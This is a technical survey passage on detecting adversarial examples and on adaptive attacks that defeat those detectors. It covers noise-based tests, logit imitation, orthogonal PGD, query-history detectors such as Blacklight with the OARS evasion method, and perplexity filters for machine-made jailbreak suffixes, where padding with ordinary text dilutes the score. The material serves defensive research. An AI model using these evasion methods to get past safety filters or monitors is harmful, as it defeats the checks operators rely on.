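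*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both kinds of attacker on web-shop pages that an AI agent has to read, with the attacker controlling content on the page. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, the amount of noise mattered most. Raising the purifier's noise level from 0.048 to 0.175 increased accuracy under attack from 33.3% to 75.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.5%.

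The adaptive test covered two sanitisers that take less compute. After the attack was adapted, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression at quality 60, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added Gaussian noise. The samples were small, and the 95% intervals span 15 to 23 points, but for each sanitiser the intervals before and after adaptation do not overlap.

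## Testing how a prediction reacts to random noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that adding moderate random noise to an adversarial example makes the true class more probable, but usually not probable enough to overtake the wrong one. Their detector therefore adds noise to the input, measures how much each of the other classes gains on the predicted class, and rejects the input if any of these gains is unusually large.

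### How the noise test works

Let $Z(x)_i$ be the logit for class $i$, and let $y$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$. When the defender adds noise $\eta$, class $i$ gains on class $y$ by

$$g_{y,i}(x,\eta)=\big(Z(x+\eta)_i-Z(x+\eta)_y\big)-\big(Z(x)_i-Z(x)_y\big).$$

Clean images also show some gain, because noise makes the network less certain, and the usual amount depends on the pair of classes. The defender therefore computes the mean $\mu_{y,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,i}$ of the gain on clean training images of class $y$. The detector averages the gain over many noisy copies of the input and standardises it:

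$$\bar g_{y,i}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{y,i}(x,\eta)\big]-\mu_{y,i}}{\sigma_{y,i}} .$$

Each pair of classes has its own threshold, and the detector rejects $x$ if $\bar g_{y,i}(x)\ge\tau_{y,i}$ for any class $i$ other than $y$.

Suppose the network labels an attacked picture of a cat as a dog, with a logit of 10 for dog and 7 for cat. The logits average 8.5 and 8 over the noisy copies, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.5, a gain of 2.5 for cat. If the gain on clean dog images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4. A clean dog image with a gain of 0.8 scores only 0.6. A threshold of 3 would separate the two images, and the class with the excessive gain also suggests the correct label.

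Roth and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of the iterative gradient-sign attack, with changes limited to 8 brightness steps. In the adaptive version, the attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, as Carlini and Wagner had averaged over random networks to defeat dropout.

| Network | False positives, unaware test | Detection, unaware attack | False positives, adaptive test | Detection, adaptive attack |
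|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught at least 99.6% of their attacks on each of five ImageNet networks, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it, but 29% of the adaptive examples for the WideResNet went undetected.

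### Imitating natural logits

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why averaging over the noise was not enough. Before standardisation, the score for class $i$ is the predicted class's lead over $i$ on the original input, minus its average lead on the noisy copies. An image therefore scores high if the lead is unusually large without noise or unusually small with it. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops close to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily reverses the prediction. PGD makes the lead as large as it can, so the lead is abnormally large without noise. Averaging over noisy copies makes PGD's examples more stable, but their lead without noise is still abnormally large.

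To pass, an adversarial image needs ordinary logits both with and without noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, made this the attacker's goal. For each class $t$, they computed the average logits of natural images that the network assigns to $t$, first without noise ($h_t$) and then with it ($h'_t$). The attack minimises

$$\alpha\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2+(1-\alpha)\,\|Z(x'+\eta)-h'_t\|_2 ,$$

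with $\alpha=0.25$ and the same limit of 8 brightness steps. An image with the average logits of class $t$ also gets the label $t$, so one objective serves to fool both the classifier and the detector.

Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger detector to attack. They trained a small neural network to separate natural images from adversarial ones, using the logits of the input and the average logits of its noisy copies. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on pixel values from −1 to 1.

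| Attack | Noise test, 1% | Noise test, 5% | Trained detector, 1% | Trained detector, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high confidence | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Averaged over noisy copies | 3.6% | 48.8% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Logit imitation | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, both detectors rejected natural images more often than imitations. Changing the noise level didn't help catch the imitations. With noise a hundred times larger and a 1% false-positive rate, the noise test caught none of them, though it caught 78% of the examples averaged over noisy copies. Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so the joint success rate of logit imitation was about 97% or higher.

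Tramèr and colleagues independently found a similar attack and ran it on Roth and colleagues' own code. They made each adversarial example match the logits of a single natural image from another class instead of a class average. The noise test caught 17% of these examples. A version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because rejecting an image that fails any of ten tests requires looser thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the logit-matching loss over the noise, detection fell to zero.

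Both groups attacked ordinary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that logits are much harder to copy when the classifier has been trained on adversarial examples. They leave open how well the noise test would work on such a classifier.

### Retraining the detector on each new attack

A defender who learns of the imitation attack can train a detector on examples of it. Hosseini and colleagues did this, and the new detector caught 62.7% of imitations at a 5% false-positive rate. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, so that each step also made the detector more likely to classify the image as natural, and detection fell to 1.7%.

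They then repeated the exchange 25 times. In each round they generated 1,000 adversarial examples that targeted the current detector, then trained it for five passes on those examples and 1,000 natural images. After the last round they ran a new attack on the final detector.

| Detector | Imitation, 1% false positives | Imitation, 5% | New adaptive attack, 1% | New adaptive attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
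| Trained once on imitations | 26.6% | 62.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | 49.4% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

After retraining, the detector recognised the older imitation attack but gave almost no protection against new examples, all of which also fooled the classifier. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the logits of natural and adversarial images are not fundamentally distinguishable. The experiment covered only one classifier and one small detector that received 20 numbers per image, so a detector with more information or much longer training might still work.

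### Why the developers' own tests misled them

Tramèr and colleagues ran stronger attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, and defeated or weakened every one. Nearly all of these defences, unlike most from 2017, came with an adaptive test by their developers. Five of the thirteen, including the noise test, reject suspicious inputs. In the other four, the developers' attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength.

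Hu and colleagues built a detector to catch both kinds of abnormal example described above. It rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label, which indicates excessive confidence. Their adaptive attack combined four loss terms, most of them unweighted, so the term for fooling the classifier could easily outweigh the rest. Their code also left out a standard operation that keeps the attack's steps the same size. When a classifier is confident, the gradient can be smaller than 0.00001, so without that operation the attack barely changes the image. Changing the loss function raised the success rate from 8.5% to 32%, which suggested a problem because the difference is usually a few points.

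Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made a high-confidence adversarial example and blended it with the original image. They then adjusted the blend by binary search, moving it towards the original if it was too confident and away if it was too sensitive to noise. This usually found a blend that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

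Li and colleagues' detector also had too many terms. It classifies images with generative models, adds four quantities to get each class's logit, and rejects images whose class probabilities are far from the average for their class. Standard attacks couldn't reduce its accuracy to zero even with very large pixel changes, which suggested a problem with the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four quantities differed much between classes. For CIFAR-10, the defence first extracts features with an ordinary network, so they attacked those features instead of the logits. They gave the adversarial image the features of a natural image from another class. Everything the defence computed from those features then looked natural, and the attack succeeded every time.

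Yang and colleagues' detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. When Yang and colleagues attacked it themselves, the attack failed on some recordings even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a flaw in the attack code but could not check because it had not been released. They built an attack that pushed the full recording towards a chosen sentence and the first part towards the start of that sentence. It always succeeded, and the median of the largest change to any sample rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels.

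Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class on adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to withstand their attacks. If the classifier labels an image a dog, only the dog detector has to accept it. The developers' own attack raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes, so it could use its limited distortion to satisfy the ship detector even when the classifier's label was dog. Tramèr and colleagues tried each wrong class in turn and raised only the matching detector's score. At a 5% false-positive rate, this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense, which takes its label from the detectors, dropped from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. This defense was the only one of the five detectors to keep a substantial part of its protection,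 though a classifier trained on adversarial examples in the usual way did better than the 37%.

### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

The attack on Yin and colleagues' detector worked on one goal at a time, first getting the wrong label and then evading the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a general method in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Attacks usually minimise a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. That sum can keep falling because the detector's score falls, even when the image already evades the detector and the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the distortion goes towards a constraint that the image already meets. There may also be no single weight that suits the whole search, because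 the best balance can change as the image changes.

Their simpler method, selective gradient descent, has no weight. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the next step reduces the classifier's loss $L$. If it does, the next step reduces the detector's score $s$. But when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal projected gradient descent avoids this by removing the part of the step that would affect the other goal. While the label is still wrong for the attacker's purpose, the image moves against

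$$d=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|_2^2}\,\nabla s ,$$

and once the classifier gives the target label, $L$ and $s$ swap places. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have the projection the wrong way round, but the text describes this version.)

For example, in a two-pixel image with $\nabla L=(3,1)$ and $\nabla s=(-1,0)$, a step of 0.1 against $\nabla L$ cuts the classifier's loss by about 1.0 but raises the detector's score by 0.3. The corrected direction is $d=(0,1)$, which changes only the second pixel. A step of 0.1 against $d$ cuts the loss by only 0.1 but leaves the detector's score unchanged.

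Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four previously undefeated detectors. The honeypot defence adds weaknesses to the network during training, so that attacks tend to exploit them and leave a recognisable pattern. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a copy that works on a transformed image. The last detector uses ideas from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, and examines differences between neighbouring pixels.

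The table gives the joint success rate for randomly chosen target classes. A limit of 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness steps, and 0.031 is about 8. Where Bryniarski and colleagues ran both attacks, the rate is for the better one.

| Detector | Developers' result | 5% false positives, limit 0.01 | 5% false positives, limit 0.031 | 50% false positives, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
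| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

Even at a 50% false-positive rate, each detector stopped only a minority of these attacks. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a differentiable neural network.

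Selective descent sometimes worked better than the orthogonal method. Against dense layer analysis at the smaller limit, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal method 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to be designed for a particular defence.

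### Image detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use many of the same signals. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* adds noise to a medical scan and rejects it if the prediction shifts too far. *A Few Large Shifts* looks for sudden changes between layers. The defender trains small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. One score rises when large reconstruction errors are concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures how much mild transformations of the image change the prediction, relative to how much they change the features. In comparisons of image pairs, attacks produced an abnormal jump between layers in 88% of cases, while harmless transformations did so in 4%.

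*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tests its detector on attacks made by methods other than the one used to choose its features. This checks whether the detector generalises to new attacks, but those attacks don't necessarily try to evade it. *USAD* (2026) describes a full-knowledge attack on its own detector. The detector compares a whole batch of images with clean ones, and the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight to balance the two terms.

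The weight an attack puts on evasion can decide the result. *TriScore* (2026) shows this by attacking its detector of the same name, which flags inputs unlike the training data, with different evasion weights $\lambda$. The table gives the joint success rate at a 5% false-positive rate for two of the four networks tested.

| Weight $\lambda$ | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaware attack) | 77.0% | 16.3% |
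| 0.25 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 21.6% |

A developer who tried only $\lambda=4$ would have reported that the detector stopped more than three quarters of adaptive attacks. When the attack used the best weight for each network, 86% to 99% of attempts succeeded, and the developers say that TriScore does not resist this attack. The same images evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted those detectors.

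Other groups train the detector against adaptive attacks, as Hosseini and colleagues did. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector to reduce it. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a second full-sized network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to correctly label images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. An image's score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label, and each class has a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images.

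On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the adversarial examples within 8 brightness steps that fooled the classifier also evaded the verifier, whether or not the verifier had trained on that kind of attack. The share of all attempts that fool both could be lower. The verifier's AUROC was 79%, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 21.5% of PGD examples. These results are still much better than those of Hosseini and colleagues' retrained detector, probably because the verifier examines the whole image and learns the correct labels of attacked images.

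The verifier let through 95.6% of examples from an attack measured by L2 distortion, which it had not trained on. That attack was allowed larger changes. Its limit was 3.0, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps gives an L2 distortion of only 1.7. STL-10 images are larger, so the same limit allows less change per pixel, and only 37.6% of examples passed.

The adaptive results for TriScore and the verifier come from their own developers. Given what Tramèr's and Bryniarski's groups found when they repeated such tests, the attack success rates are best read as minimums. A comparison of detectors for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in a scene, supports this reading. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a patch detector and an attack designed to evade it. The attack also reduced the detection rates of two other groups' detectors well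 below what those groups had reported against adaptive attackers, although it was not optimised against either detector. However, the patches that evaded SpaNN were less effective at fooling the model.

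## Comparing each query with earlier queries

The detectors in the previous sections judge each input separately, and attackers with full knowledge of the model evaded nearly all of them. But many companies keep their model on a server, where users can only send images and receive answers. An attacker there cannot compute gradients and has to search by trial and error, which researchers call a black-box attack. A defender can store incoming queries and flag a new one that is too close to earlier ones.

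### Why an attacker's queries resemble each other

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this defence and tested it against two kinds of search. The first estimates the gradient from the model's answers. If the service returns class probabilities, the NES attack (natural evolution strategies) adds random noise $u_i$ of size $\sigma$ to the image $n$ times and computes

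$$\widehat{\nabla L}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i ,$$

where $L$ is the attacker's loss. The estimate describes the slope at $x$ only if the noisy copies stay close to $x$. If the service returns only a label, the attacker must send a cluster of queries around each noisy copy and count how often each label comes back. With the default settings, one step takes 4 clusters of 50 queries, or 200 nearly identical images.

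The second kind of search, the boundary attack, starts from an image that already has the wrong label. It moves this image towards the original in small steps and keeps only the steps that preserve the wrong label. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against the target doesn't send the series of similar queries that this method detects. Both groups propose to address this by training the classifier on adversarial examples made for other models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this training raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

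### Distance to the nearest stored queries

Chen and colleagues store each account's queries separately. They avoid comparing raw pixels, because rotating an image slightly changes many pixel values at once. Instead, a neural network $E$, the similarity encoder, turns each CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers. In training, one part of the loss pulls an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy together, and another part pushes different images apart. The detector's score is the mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries,

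$$s(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big\|E(x)-E(x_{(i)})\big\|_2 ,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest. A score below the threshold raises the alarm, and the defender then bans the account and clears its history.

The threshold is set so that 0.1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would raise a false alarm if one user sent them all in random order. The rate on new images could be higher, because the encoder was trained on these same images. But most users send far fewer than 50,000 images, so there are fewer chances for two of their queries to match closely.

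The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm, and it usually raises one almost immediately after that. The unmodified boundary attack set off one alarm for every 51 queries. Because the attacker loses an account with each alarm, Chen and colleagues measure the defence by the number of alarms per adversarial example.

They also designed adaptive attacks called query blinding. The attacker alters every query, for example by changing its brightness, hoping that the detector no longer matches it to earlier queries while the classifier still gives the same label. In the strongest version, a neural network learns alterations that keep the label but move the image as far as possible from the original. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with queries and alarms averaged over successful attacks.

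| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| NES with changed brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with learned alterations | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary attack with learned alterations | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Substitute model trained on distant queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

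The encoder helps most against large alterations. The learned alterations caused 97 alarms, but would have caused only 12 if the score were plain pixel distance.

Storing past queries costs little. Each query takes 512 bytes, so a user who sends 1,800 queries a minute, the rate Google's image service allowed, would take up 5.5 GB in 100 hours. An attacker could keep a single account by waiting for the store to empty before each alarm, but 97 waits of 100 hours would take more than a year. If the defender instead keeps each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push old queries out by sending unrelated images. That takes about 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500, compared with $20 for the best attack without the defence.

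The defence works less well when the service returns probabilities, because the attacker can query two points far from $x$, on a straight line through it, and extrapolate to estimate the probability at $x$. If the probability of the true class is 0.60 at a distance of 10 and 0.59 at 11, the estimate at $x$ is 0.70. Chen and colleagues found that this trick lets the NES attack succeed against their detector.

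### Blacklight and the shared store

Banning accounts helps little if attackers can easily get new ones. Li and colleagues therefore compare each query with earlier queries from all users and reject any that match. Their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints of the images because comparing the raw images would be too slow. Checking one ImageNet photograph against a million others took 23 minutes on their server.

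To make a fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the pixel values to steps of 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and writes them out in one long row. It then takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet) and applies a hash function, which turns each run into a number that looks random. A secret value, the salt, goes into the calculation so that an attacker cannot predict the result. The 50 largest hashes form the fingerprint $S(x)$, and Blacklight rejects the query if

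$$\max_{y\,\in\,\text{store}}\big|S(x)\cap S(y)\big|>25 ,$$

that is, if it shares more than half its hashes with any stored query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and 3,053 overlapping runs. Moving one value to a different rounding level alters at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of them, so the new fingerprint will usually share 49 or all 50 hashes with the old one. To get below the threshold, an attacker has to alter about half of the runs, which takes at least 76 well-spaced changes.

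Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 against a persistent attacker who had many accounts and could send up to 100,000 queries. HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack) is a faster version of the boundary attack that also estimates gradients, and the ECO attack searches over blocks of pixels.

| Attack | Queries before first alarm, Chen / Blacklight | Queries flagged, Chen / Blacklight | Attacks that succeed, Chen / Blacklight |
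|---|---|---|---|
| NES with probabilities | 52 / 2 | 1.8% / 98.4% | 97% / 0% |
| Boundary | 54 / 28 | 1.0% / 68.8% | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 53 / 2 | 1.8% / 99.6% | 78% / 0% |
| HSJA | 52 / 6 | 1.7% / 96.4% | 100% / 0% |

Chen and colleagues' detector flags fewer than 2% of the queries because it clears the history after each alarm. It relies on the ban to stop the attacker, and in this test the ban had no effect.

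Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test sets. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) measured 0.2% on about a million small images. The higher rate may be due to the number of stored queries. The score is a maximum over all of them, so each added query increases the chance that a harmless image matches one by accident.

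A fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up to 1,600 bytes, and Li and colleagues estimate that a million queries require 2 GB of storage. They suggest deleting the stored fingerprints and changing the salt about once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but on CIFAR-10 the fastest attack would need 1,092 resets, or about three years, because the detector would accept hardly more than one query each day.

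### Harmless queries that look like an attack

Both groups measured false positives on collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but real users often send similar images. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of frames with the same background. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 sequences with the recommended settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. When they tuned Blacklight to flag none of the sequences, it detected only 53% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet.

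Repeated uploads cause the same problem. Identical files have identical fingerprints, so Blacklight rejects the second copy even if a different user sends it. A popular picture would therefore get an answer only once between resets. The defender could return the earlier answer for an exact copy, since that gives an attacker no new information, but this would not help with a cropped or recompressed copy. Chen and colleagues' detector averages across 50 neighbours from one account, so an occasional duplicate does not trigger it, but a camera that sends all its frames from one account would.

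### Attacks that keep their queries apart

Li and colleagues tested attackers who added noise to each query or rotated it, and Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. But those attackers chose the amount of noise in advance. Feng and colleagues noticed that each rejection gives the attacker information about how similar queries can be without being rejected, and used this information to guide the attack. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), does not require the attacker to know which detector is in use, or whether there is one.

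The attacker first looks for the smallest noise that the detector mostly accepts. Suppose the detector rejects every query with noise of 0.02 and accepts every query with noise of 0.10. The attacker tries 0.06 and, if most queries pass, then tries 0.04, halving the range each time. The attacker then uses noise of the size found to estimate gradients, and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. The attacker finds the step size and the precision of the boundary search in the same way.

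Query blinding adds noise that the attack does not account for, which makes the answers less reliable. OARS instead increases the noise that the attack already uses. The attacker knows what noise went into each query, so the gradient estimate becomes coarser but remains usable.

None of six ordinary attacks succeeded against Blacklight, and the best success rate with query blinding was 33%. The table shows how the same attacks performed with OARS when distortion was limited to 0.05. QEBA is a variant of HSJA, while Square and SurFree search in random directions without estimating gradients. The query counts are averages over successful attacks and include the queries used to find the right noise.

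| Attack | Model output used | Goal | CIFAR-10: success, queries | ImageNet: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | Chosen class | 99%, 1,540 | 100%, 10,551 |
| Square | Probabilities | Any wrong class | 93%, 218 | 84%, 173 |
| HSJA | Label only | Chosen class | 82%, 1,615 | 50%, 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label only | Chosen class | 98%, 1,294 | 50%, 37,924 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong class | 81%, 145 | 93%, 1,006 |
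| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong class | 98%, 3,302 | 38%, 4,262 |

Blacklight still gives some protection on ImageNet when the service returns only labels and the attacker wants a particular wrong class. In the other settings, at least one attack succeeds more than 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues had similar success against PIHA, which uses a different image hash, and against a detector for malware classifiers.

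Ordinary attacks, without OARS, succeeded against Chen and colleagues' detector at least 98% of the time. They used between 2 and 21 accounts, compared with 82 or more in the original tests. The detector raises an alarm about every 51 queries, so it gives less protection against attacks that need fewer queries. HSJA needed 1,063 queries and therefore 21 accounts.

Changing Blacklight's settings did not help much. Feng and colleagues lowered its threshold for rejecting a query from 25 shared hashes out of 50 to about 15. This raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because OARS spaced the queries further apart in response. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left the Square attack with a 95% success rate on CIFAR-10. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda,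 Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures, so part of the trade-off between detection and false alarms does not depend on the particular detector.

Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, which would hide the information that OARS uses. An attacker could still recognise random answers from their distribution. A harmless user who sends the same unaltered image twice might also get a wrong label.

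### Designs and attacks from 2026

Lee and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by adding a second test. The first phase resembles Blacklight but uses coarser rounding with a random element, and it collects similar queries into groups. Once a group has 15 members, the second phase tracks how the classifier's probability for one class changes from one query to the next. In an attack this probability drifts because each query builds on earlier answers, while for camera stills it should vary without a pattern. They use the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, to distinguish the two cases.

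The combined detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included the camera stills. On average it needed up to 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and it used less than 26 MB of memory. The result for video is encouraging but may not hold for all footage. If a car drives slowly towards the camera, the probability assigned to "car" will probably rise steadily, much as it would in an attack.

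Lee and colleagues also ran OARS with HSJA and the boundary attack against their first phase, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weak evidence of security, because both attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in the same experiment, whereas Feng and colleagues had success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues' version of HSJA needed at least 20,000 queries even without a defence, while Li and colleagues report a median of 957 on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. The experiment did not include an attack on the second phase. An attacker might weaken the correlation by shuffling the queries within each gradient estimate, since their order does not affect the result.

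The same paper describes a simple way to evade Blacklight's fingerprints. The attacker changes one random pixel in every run of 20 values by a full rounding step, up or down. About 150 such changes alter nearly every hash of a CIFAR-10 image. Combined with the boundary attack, this method produced an adversarial image with little visible distortion, though Lee and colleagues give no success rate.

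*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack on ImageNet that Blacklight never detected at its official settings, although it detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time. The paper attributes the evasion to randomness in the attack's queries, which keeps their fingerprints from matching.

### What the extra cost is worth

These detectors still stop attackers who use standard tools unchanged, but attackers who adapt them pay little extra. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack needs about 900 queries without a defence and 1,540 against Blacklight. Online services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

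Those figures leave out failed attempts. HSJA succeeded half the time on ImageNet, so an attacker would pay on average for one failure per success, and a failure can use up to 100,000 queries, or $150. That might discourage someone who needs a particular wrong label for many images, but it would hardly matter to someone who wants to get past an identity check once. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can use SurFree for about $1.50.

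A defender could make attacks more expensive by combining the shared store with bans. OARS has to trigger rejections to determine how far apart its queries must be, while a harmless user who sends 1,000 unrelated images could expect about two rejections at a rate of 0.2%. Banning accounts after, say, ten rejections would force the attacker to keep buying new ones. But it would also soon ban anyone who sends frames from a security camera, unless the defender can reliably tell such traffic from an attack.

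## Perplexity filters for prompts

An attacker can build a jailbreak suffix on an open model and send only the finished prompt. The defender must then judge that prompt without a series of queries to compare. Machine-made suffixes often look like random strings, so a perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

### Perplexity and dilution

A language model processes a prompt one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition for a prompt of $t$ tokens:

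$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The quantity $-\ln p$ is called the surprisal of a token and is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 0.7, 2.3, 1.6 and 4.6 nats, the average is 2.3, and the perplexity is 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position would also give a perplexity of 10. If the last token had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be 100.

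Perplexity depends on an average over tokens, so ordinary text can dilute a strange suffix. For example, 180 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats each have a perplexity of about 20. Adding 20 odd tokens that average 8 nats raises the overall average to only 3.5 and the perplexity to about 33, which a harmless prompt on an unusual subject could easily reach. With the same 20 odd tokens, the perplexity would be about 245 if there were only 20 ordinary tokens and about 22 if there were 980. An attacker can therefore get under a threshold by adding ordinary text to the request.

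A defender can avoid dilution by computing perplexity over short windows and using the highest value as the score. A window that contains only the odd tokens has a perplexity of about 3,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. But a few unusual words in a harmless prompt can also fill a short window, and longer prompts have more windows where this can happen.

### Thresholds on the whole prompt

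Alon and Kamfonas measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model. They made about 1,400 attack prompts with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), Zou and colleagues' method for finding suffixes by swapping tokens. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except some that still had the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts. Alon and Kamfonas did not count those as real attacks.

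The attacks were compared with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Most of the harmless prompts had low perplexity, but some had perplexity ten times as high as that of the attacks. High perplexity was common in single words and short phrases, especially when these contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

The table shows how well two simple thresholds worked on the test data. The F2 score combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and gives more weight to the detection rate.

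| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

These scores imply that the threshold of 400 caught almost every machine-made attack but also flagged roughly 270 of about 26,000 harmless prompts. The false-positive rate was only about 1%, but there were nearly as many false alarms as attacks in the test set. Attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic, so the ratio of false alarms to attacks would be higher there.

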